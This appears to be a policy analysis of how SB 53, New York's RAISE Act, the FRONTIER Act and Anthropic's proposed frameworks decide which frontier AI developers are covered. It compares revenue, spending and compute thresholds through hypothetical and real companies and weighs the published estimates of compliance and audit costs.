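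The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations also wanted duties to depend on a model's risk. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they complained that SB 53 would impose significant costs on responsible models while missing dangerous ones from small companies. The associations' members include large technology companies, which would lose nothing if their small rivals had the same duties, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

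Governor Newsom had gone further when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The committee's analysts described a case that fits his warning. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work, but the case shows that a dangerous capability does not always require a frontier model. SB 53 would not cover a system like this even if Google had built it, because the law applies only to general-purpose models. A rule based entirely on a model's danger would have to drop that limit too.

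### The legislature's finding on smaller companies

California's legislators partly accepted the objection. In the enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, they found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. They also encouraged developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but did not require them to.

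It is reasonable to treat this danger as a future one for models behind the frontier. That is harder to defend when a small company has already trained a model above 10^26 operations, because the act classes that model as a frontier model. The finding gives no reason to expect the model's risks to arrive later than those of a similar model from a large company. Chilson thought the exemption reflected Senator Wiener's need to build a coalition, and he advised companies that rely on it to plan for it to be narrowed or removed.

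The Department of Technology's recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The committee's analysts expected that these might include criteria based on what models can do. But the act directs the department to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies. So a capability test could change which models count as frontier models, but company size would still determine which developers have the main duties.

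The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether the test is simple and outsiders can check it. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion and fairly badly on the second. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, still listed which companies to cover among California's choices in implementing the law.

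### Matching the threshold to the purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorted thresholds into four families, with an example of each from outside AI.

| Family | Possible test for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules exempt businesses with 10 or fewer employees from keeping some injury records |
| Cost | Computing used to train a model | US clean air law requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
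| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU law puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The working group advised matching the threshold to the policy's purpose, but this is hard to apply to SB 53 because the law has two purposes. The legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems and to avoid burdening smaller companies. A revenue test suits the second purpose but has little to do with the first.

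One solution is to apply the advice to each duty separately. The working group described the task as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations", which allows different tests within one law. A revenue test would then suit duties that mainly take up staff time, such as the yearly review of a safety framework, but not the duty to publish risk assessment results, because those results help to show whether the model is dangerous. SB 53 uses the revenue test for both duties.

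The working group's caution about company-level tests was also limited to "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. For example, even OpenAI and Anthropic might have looked fairly small by headcount. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses AI-derived revenue and AI research spending, which are more specific to the industry, but a small developer of a risky model could still fall below both thresholds.

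The working group was also unwilling to rely on compute alone. Text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, so the same figure means different things for each. Compute also doesn't measure how widely a model is distributed, since a model that anyone can download may have used the same amount as one its developer keeps in the laboratory.

The objection that a revenue test treats equally dangerous models differently also counts against compute thresholds such as 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that models with identical capabilities may face different rules. A developer can shrink a large model by pruning, which removes some of its parameters, or by quantization, which stores them less precisely, and the smaller model keeps much of the original's ability. New York's original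 RAISE Act covered some distilled models for a similar reason, but the 2026 amendment dropped them.

### Compute first, then capability

The usual approach is to select models first by compute and then by a measure closer to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers a third measure besides compute and capability, an estimate of the risk itself. This would be best in theory, but such estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

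Some other industries regulate by risk. US aviation guidance holds that a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate nearly that precisely how likely an AI model is to help someone build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggested using risk estimates to help decide which capabilities should trigger more safeguards, and then testing for those capabilities. They were writing about decisions to train or release a model, but their reasoning applies fairly well to deciding which companies a law should cover.

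Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, giving their own views, also recommended pairing compute with capability evaluations to California's working group in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025). They called compute "an excellent initial filter" and thought capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. A law on these lines might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to test it for certain abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A developer whose model showed any of these abilities would have the full duties, even with no revenue, while other developers would have only basic duties.

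The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can rebut the presumption that a model poses systemic risk by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would move to a capability test more gradually. Its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capabilities. ARI argued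 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that an agency needs the power to adjust coverage because Congress can take years to amend a law, even when there is general agreement.

ARI's blueprint is meant for "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" and still has a test of company size. A capability test would replace only the part of the definition that concerns the model. The size test measures spending, so it would cover a laboratory with large training costs and no sales. But it would exempt a company that trained a dangerous model for $60 million and little else that year. Arnold and Bernardo also accepted size limits, and listed small businesses and some startups among the groups that a legislature might exempt or give lighter duties. It seems possible, then, to support capability tests without opposing every exemption for small companies.

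### Late results and weak tests

The main practical objection to capability tests is still that the results arrive too late for some duties, such as the rules on training data that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives as an example. Before the tests are finished, someone could also steal the model, or it could cause an accident in the laboratory.

A compute filter solves part of this problem. A developer planning a run above 10^26 operations would know in advance that it must protect and test the model, and only the heavier duties would depend on the test results. Tests on partly trained versions could give some warning. Even so, a startup with a bad result might have to write a safety framework in a hurry, when it most needed to have one already in place.

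Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern that developers would avoid testing is also weaker when the law filters models by compute first, because it can then require tests for every model above the compute threshold. The EU's presumption addresses the concern even better, since a developer that doesn't test its model has no evidence to rebut the presumption. The problem remains for models below the threshold, where a developer that reports a dangerous ability might bring new duties on itself.

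Even when tests are compulsory, developers have a reason to test badly. Koessler and colleagues warned that risk thresholds might encourage "artificially low risk estimates", and a capability threshold could have the same effect. A developer might give a model only a few attempts at a task, or withhold the software tools a real attacker would use. Independent testing would help, and ARI would have the government examine covered developers from the start. SB 53 does not provide for examiners or audits.

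Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but checking training compute requires records of how the developer used its chips. Outside checks matter because self-reporting has failed before. The California working group cited an earlier New York AI law that few companies complied with because it let them decide for themselves whether they were covered.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's approach by arguing that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so the law should first collect the information needed to develop them. This is a good reason to delay a capability test, but a weaker reason to exempt small developers from disclosure, because their test results would be part of that information.

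### An exemption as a judgement about cost and probability

A legislature can defend an exemption by arguing that the full duties would prevent too little harm to justify their cost, without claiming that small developers are safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that the full duties cost a developer $2 million a year and that their only benefit is to make a $1 billion disaster less likely. The duties are worth the money if they reduce the yearly probability of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. This calculation does not depend on the developer's revenue, so a low-revenue developer should be exempt only if the duties would cost it more in some way or prevent less harm.

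The costs may well be higher. A company with $20 million in revenue would spend $2 million, a tenth of its revenue, on these duties and might decide not to train a frontier model. The public would then lose a company that could compete with the largest developers, as well as the $2 million. Chilson acknowledged the practical argument that the exemption might stop the law from protecting incumbents and encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs.

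The benefit may also be smaller, because a company with little revenue usually has few customers who could misuse its model. This is probably the best argument that revenue is related to risk, and it resembles the working group's impact family. It fails for a model the developer gives away, which can have millions of users and earn nothing. It also fails for theft and for accidents inside the laboratory, where a small company may be more exposed if it has few security staff.

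Whether the duties are worthwhile for any one developer does not depend on how many developers are exempt. Supporters of an exemption sometimes add that it affects very few developers, but that limits the total savings as much as the total risk from exempt companies.

### Which arguments apply to every exemption

The consistency argument applies to any test of company size, whether it measures revenue, spending or staff. It is strongest against exempting small developers from testing their models and disclosing the results, since that is how anyone would learn that a model was dangerous. It is weaker against reducing their paperwork. The FRONTIER Act fits the argument better than SB 53 does, because the act would require even its lowest tier to include risk assessments in transparency reports.

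The example of DeepSeek also counts against size tests in general, though less against those with low thresholds. Few companies could train a frontier model and stay below ARI's $100 million threshold, while many more could stay below $1 billion.

The common objection that a revenue threshold would cover banks and retailers hardly matters in SB 53, because the threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The objection that it would miss laboratories with no sales is more serious, but a legislature could address it by adding spending as an alternative test, while still exempting small companies.

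A legislature concerned mainly about the cost to startups could reduce that cost while still basing the duties on the model's danger. It could give small developers longer to comply, or have a public body such as CAISI run the tests for them.

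## Which developers each rule would cover

Three hypothetical companies illustrate which developers tests of revenue, spending and compute might treat differently. Each company has no affiliates and has trained one general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the usual US compute threshold.

- Company A is a laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research.
- Company B sells access to its model. It earned $120 million last year and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years, about $400 million in each.
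- Company C is a retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It has spent $200 million on AI in total, most of it on this model.

### Three companies with the same model

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original RAISE Act also had a cost threshold, covering a directly trained model only if the computing cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and Dario Amodei said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $40 million, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations at the same cost per operation would cost between $110 million and $220 million. This section therefore assumes that each run cost $150 million.

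| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Lower tier | Lower tier | Large |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Large | Lowest tier |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's 2026 framework each place their main duties on only one of these companies, a different one in each case.

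Company A stays in SB 53's lower tier because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts spending, and Company A's passes $1 billion within eight months, but the act's upper tiers also require more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A single $51 million licensing deal would move Company A up a tier with no change to its model. Anthropic's framework covers a developer that meets either the revenue test or the spending test, so Company A's spending is enough for it to be covered.

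If Company A uses its model only internally, California's lower tier does not require it to publish anything. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and in the text that AGORA reproduces, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Company A would have to report serious incidents, but California counts stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, counts both even if nobody is hurt. It would not require Company A to have a safety framework or a yearly audit, but the company would have to report a theft of its model weights to the government.

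Company B is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act because its revenue and its $1.2 billion in spending over three years both meet the thresholds. Its $120 million in revenue is less than a quarter of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic's 2026 framework exempts it completely, since it spends well under $1 billion in any one year and the framework has no lower tier. The framework would have covered Company B if it had spent the same $1.2 billion in a single year, even if the model were identical.

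Company C is large under SB 53 because the law counts revenue from every line of business. Under the FRONTIER Act it has only the basic duties, because the $200 million it spends on AI is a fifth of the spending threshold. Concern about burdens on small companies cannot justify this lighter treatment, since Company C could afford a safety framework more easily than Company A or Company B. A better defence is that a company spending so little on AI is less likely to discover a new and dangerous capability. That may be true of Company C's future work, but it has already trained a model as large as Company A's and Company B's.

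Anthropic's 2026 framework would exempt Company C, assuming less than $500 million of its revenue comes from AI. The closest real example in Epoch AI's data is the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, by a low-precision estimate. SB 53 would not apply to Metabrain because the model used about a ninth of the required compute. Metabrain passes the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework, but Aramco's oil sales would not count towards the revenue test.

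The results for Anthropic's 2025 figures depend on how one reads them. The table assumes that a company is covered if it exceeds either financial threshold, and that all revenue counts. If a company were instead exempt whenever it fell below either threshold, Company A and Company B would both be exempt. Company C might still be covered, because Anthropic did not limit "capital expenditures" to AI, and a retailer can spend $1 billion a year on shops and warehouses.

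The original RAISE Act covers all three because it applies a training-cost test regardless of business size. The New York State Senate text required more than $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models, so one $150 million run is enough. If each run had cost $90 million, the act would have covered none of them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* correctly says that both the original definition and the expected revenue test capture the country's largest AI developers, but the two tests give different results for Company A and Company B. The full duties stopped applying to both companies when New York adopted the revenue test in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

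*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a two-tier draft federal bill that a LinkedIn post, citing Politico, attributed to Anthropic. The draft does not name the company, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, and the upper tier has a $500 million revenue test. All three companies would therefore be in at least the lower tier, whereas Anthropic's June framework exempts Companies B and C. Company A would reach the upper tier only if the draft, like the June framework, let spending substitute for revenue.

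### How many models pass the compute thresholds

These comparisons assume a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and two research institutes disagree about whether any exists. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

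Carnegie is right that some models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data to do so. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and rates the estimate as high-precision because it draws on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Even if the true figure were a quarter of this, Grok 3 would still be above the threshold. The threshold was also never several orders of magnitude away, since the original GPT-4 had already used about a fifth of 10^26 operations.

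The evidence about OpenAI was weaker at that time. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, and the true figure would have to be about 1.6 times that for the model to pass 10^26. The list gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls this speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

The list contains 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have two each, while Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco have one each. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not rule out. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, though eight of the 33, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

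Many of these figures are indirect. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish Grok 3 from GPT-4, but not to determine whether a model near a threshold has passed it.

No equally complete count exists for late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. EconoTimes, reporting David Sacks's remarks of 30 November, put leading models at roughly 10^27. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. That projection counts all versions built on one training run as a single model and excludes unannounced models, so it would not include a laboratory like Company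 A.

Brookings also estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This conflicts with its claim that no model passes 10^26, because a company is a large frontier developer under SB 53 only if it has trained, or started to train, such a model. The estimate may still be about right, but Brookings seems to have listed rich AI companies rather than applied both the revenue and compute tests. In mid-2025 Meta's largest model was at 5.2 × 10^25, and Microsoft had no models on Epoch AI's list. Brookings did not name xAI, which had the clearest case for coverage.

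### Five real developers

The thresholds hardly matter for the most successful laboratories. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, enough to pass SB 53's annual revenue threshold about every four days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025 and had doubled by August 2026, according to figures in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65 billion ahead of expected IPO*.

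The table shows five less obvious cases, as if every rule had been in force on the date given.

| Developer and date | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Billions with affiliates | About $7 billion (rough calculation) | Large | Probably large | Covered |
| Safe Superintelligence, August 2026 | Not public | None reported in July | Not public; $7 billion raised | Lower tier at most | Lowest tier at most | Depends on compute and spending |
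| Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Not public | No public accounts | Not public; billions raised | Probably lower tier at most | Depends on all three tests | Depends on compute and spending |
| DeepSeek, October 2025 | Below 10^26 (outside estimates) | Does not affect the result | Does not affect the result | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | About 1 to 2 × 10^25 (rough calculation) | No public accounts | No public accounts | Probably outside | Probably outside | Depends on revenue and spending |

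**xAI** was less than two years old when it released Grok 3, and it had not published its sales for 2024, the year that SB 53 would have counted. Those sales do not matter under the enacted law, because SB 53 adds the revenue of companies under common control, and Musk also controlled SpaceX. The committee's July 2025 wording counted only the developer's own revenue, so it might have exempted xAI, the first developer known to have passed 10^26 operations.

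The $7 billion in the table is estimated from the size of the training run. Completing 4.6 × 10^26 operations in three months would take about 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each including the buildings. Even if the estimate is several times too high, xAI would still have passed $1 billion. It is a little less certain that the FRONTIER Act would cover xAI, because its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas California's includes direct control. If SpaceX did not count as an affiliate, xAI would have needed $50 million in sales of its own over three years to be covered.

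**Safe Superintelligence** is the real company most like Company A. Nobody outside it knows whether it has started a run above 10^26 operations, but it could easily pay for one. At the price assumed for the three invented companies, such a run would cost about $75 million, roughly 1 percent of the money it had raised. SB 53 does not require a developer to announce that it has started a run of this size, so the company could enter the lower tier without anyone outside it noticing. It would not have to publish anything until it released a model.

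Anthropic's framework would cover Safe Superintelligence if the company trained a large enough model and spent more than $1 billion a year. Its public fundraising figures are not enough to determine whether it meets either condition.

**Thinking Machines** sells products, so it could pass the FRONTIER Act's low revenue threshold long before California's. It used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). That would not have made Inkling a covered distilled model under the original RAISE Act, because the law's distillation clause applied only if the source model was itself a frontier model. Kimi K2.5 was almost certainly too small to be one, given how little compute its larger successor seems to have used.

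**DeepSeek** is outside SB 53 because of its compute, not its revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's compute threshold, although tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is DeepSeek's, so the company was probably below Anthropic's 10^25 threshold too. DeepSeek's finances would matter only if it trained a larger model.

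**Moonshot**, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, but training compute depends on the number active at a time, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts at only 104 billion.

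The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, so training K3 on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, and 30 trillion would take about 1.9 × 10^25. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 would have taken about 160 trillion tokens. Mistakenly counting all 2.8 trillion parameters would give 2.5 × 10^26 operations for 15 trillion tokens and wrongly put K3 over the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but even with 30 trillion tokens, it would have had to use more than four times as much compute as the rest of training to take K3 over the threshold.

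Moonshot AI seems to have made up for limited hardware with better methods. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", Fortune reported. The company said in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that scaling efficiency had improved about 2.5 times over the previous generation. If that holds generally, a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations with the new methods would match the results of one of 10^26 with the old ones.

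### Who has published a framework

SB 53 does not create a central register that would show which developers it covers, like New York's planned list of disclosure statements. It requires large frontier developers to post their safety frameworks on their own websites.

Having a framework does not show that a company meets SB 53's thresholds, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft all had one before the law required it. Microsoft had one without any model on Epoch AI's list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement of May 2024, among the policies that ask developers to publish a framework. Twenty companies signed it, more than twice Brookings' highest estimate of the number SB 53 covers. A missing framework is equally hard to interpret, because the company may be below a threshold or may be breaking the law.

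### How large the gap is

For now, SB 53's revenue threshold seems to exempt very few developers from its main duties, and possibly none. Epoch AI estimates that xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic have trained models using more than 10^26 operations, and both companies have revenue above the threshold. OpenAI and Google do too, and their recent models have probably also passed 10^26 operations. The companies most likely to have passed 10^26 operations with revenue below the threshold are well-funded laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, but there is no public evidence that either has trained a model that large.

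Exempting even a few companies could leave considerable risk, because one exempt laboratory with several billion dollars could build a model as capable as those of the companies that SB 53 fully covers. Anthropic's proposal to let spending substitute for revenue would cover such a laboratory while adding few others. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not cover it if it had almost no sales.

Some more capable models fall below the compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 competes with leading American models in some tests, yet it probably used less than a fifth of the compute that SB 53 requires. Switching between a revenue test and a spending test would make no difference to Moonshot or DeepSeek, because either test would apply only to developers whose models count as frontier models. US regulators also cannot directly control a Chinese company's release of a downloadable model. But an American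 company that matched Moonshot's efficiency would be outside SB 53 too, however much it earned.

The EU can cover such models more easily because its compute threshold is lower and, as CSIS notes, it can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations would probably include K3 too, but Moonshot would have obligations only if it also exceeded one of the financial thresholds.

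The financial tests would exempt more companies at a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP than they do at 10^26. Most of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list belonged to large corporate groups or were spending billions of dollars on AI. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu were much smaller, and Anthropic's financial tests would probably have exempted all three.

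## What compliance costs and how size limits change companies' behaviour

Whether transparency duties hurt smaller developers depends on what the duties cost, and the published estimates are few and rough. There seems to be no estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53, Illinois's audit duty, or the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's duties. The closest estimates are for a proposed federal reporting rule, an early version of the RAISE Act, and a draft of the EU AI Act.

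The claim is about the few small laboratories that train frontier models themselves. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models have no direct compliance costs in New York or California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What the published estimates count

Under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models. Its estimate of the total burden, the official US figure, was 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divided this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

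The US Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the agency that its figure was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a crypto payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At 333 hours, that is at least $1,700 an hour, so Wan was probably assuming far more work. Rinehart, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, is wary of official estimates in general. He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

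In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read an early version of the RAISE Act, which still required yearly outside audits, and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

These figures are guesses because none of them are based on a company's records. For example, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned estimate generated with Anthropic's Claude, itemises the hours for eight groups of duties. The items for later years add up to between 800 and 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600.

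Even the top of Rinehart's range, 2,810 hours, would not be a large expense for a company that trains frontier models. Those hours would cost about $416,000 at $148 an hour, the rate he found for cybersecurity consultants, or about $2.8 million at a law-firm rate of $1,000 an hour. But these figures exclude an auditor's fee and the computing needed to test a model.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) made a more careful estimate of the added cost per model of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. It used salaries, interviews with experts and the cost of similar checks in industries such as medical devices.

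| Cost | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External testing | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €1.41 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal testing figure for the smaller model is based on five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that internal testing would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute.

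The percentages in the last row seem too low because The Future Society divided the compliance cost by the full price of the chips and other hardware, which a developer can keep using after it finishes the model. Dividing by the cost of renting the same computing would give higher percentages. The organisation was also arguing for stricter rules when it published the estimate. The euro amounts are more useful, but they are rough and do not cover everything in the later Code of Practice.

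### The work that large developers already do

A law's cost to a company is the cost of the work the company would not otherwise have done. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, made this point about its research on a different part of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It said its figure of 17 percent in extra costs applied only to companies that did none of the required work already, after critics had used the figure as though it applied to every company.

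Brookings describes much of SB 53 as codifying what the major companies already claim to do. So even if the required work were identical, the law would add more to the costs of a new laboratory that had never written a safety framework than to theirs.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code probably adds costs for large developers too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it "goes far beyond current industry practices". The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), nevertheless saw the Code as evidence that such duties are manageable, pointing out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow it.

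That is decent evidence about large companies but weak evidence about small ones. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the underlying duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so most of the dozens of signatories would have no duties under it. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act, so signing shows only that a company prefers the Code to finding its own way to comply.

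### The same cost for a small and a large laboratory

Suppose that one laboratory spends $100 million a year, another spends $10 billion, and the duties cost both the same amount. The table uses three possible values for that cost. The lowest is close to the top of the chatbots' range at the consultants' rate. The middle one, $2 million, is somewhat more than The Future Society's total for one very large model. The highest allows for much more expensive audits.

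| Yearly cost of the duties | Share of $100 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| $2 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.1% |

A $2 million compliance cost equals about a week's spending for the small laboratory and less than two hours' spending for the large one. The small laboratory could otherwise pay four researchers $500,000 each with that money.

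In practice the cost is not completely fixed, because a large developer releases more models and has to test each of them. If the large laboratory released ten models a year and paid $2 million for each, its share would rise to 0.2 percent, still only a tenth of the small laboratory's share.

The example supports some relief for a laboratory that spends $100 million. It is much weaker support for a threshold of $500 million in revenue, because duties costing $2 million would take 0.4 percent of revenue at a company at that threshold. Andreessen Horowitz's argument for a revenue test is also strongest for companies far below California's threshold.

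### Testing, audits and lawsuits

Writing the reports is probably the cheapest part. A developer can include the transparency report required by SB 53 in a system card, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so companies that already publish system cards don't need a separate document. Operating in several states adds some work because the final RAISE Act kept New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer can work to that deadline everywhere, but it still has to file with both states.

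The Future Society estimates that testing accounts for about three quarters of the total compliance cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations, though the cost depends on how thorough the testing is. SB 53 largely lets developers decide how thoroughly to test, so a small company could comply with modest tests as long as it described them honestly. That would keep costs down but make the published results less informative.

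Audits are the least certain cost. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a technology trade association, called this an impossible burden because there were no certified auditors or recognised standards for such audits, and companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice did not estimate what an audit would cost. It also warned of disproportionate harm to startups, although the audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers.

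Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the bill as not particularly burdensome, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Their endorsements suggest that the two companies can afford audits, but are a poor guide to what audits would cost a developer that had only just become large.

NetChoice was right that the profession is young. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. But the paper judged that broad coverage was likely achievable at the lower of its four "assurance levels", where auditors rely more on information from the company. The two highest levels, which would require auditors to rely much less on the company's word, were not yet feasible.

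A size threshold can make good audits harder to get by limiting the number of clients available to auditors. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, so if Illinois's list is similar, an auditor with no other work would need nearly all of them as clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work.

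Legal exposure is harder to estimate, and some of it applies to small developers. Neil Chilson argued in *More on SB 53* that the whistleblower rules, most of which apply to frontier developers of every size, could become a "layoff shield". He argued that an employee facing dismissal could file a claim and get a court order on fairly weak evidence, and that the company could not suspend the order while it appealed. Chilson acknowledged that he is not a labour lawyer. The rules protect only employees responsible for critical safety risks, but in a laboratory of 15 people, a dispute with one of them could take up much of management's time.

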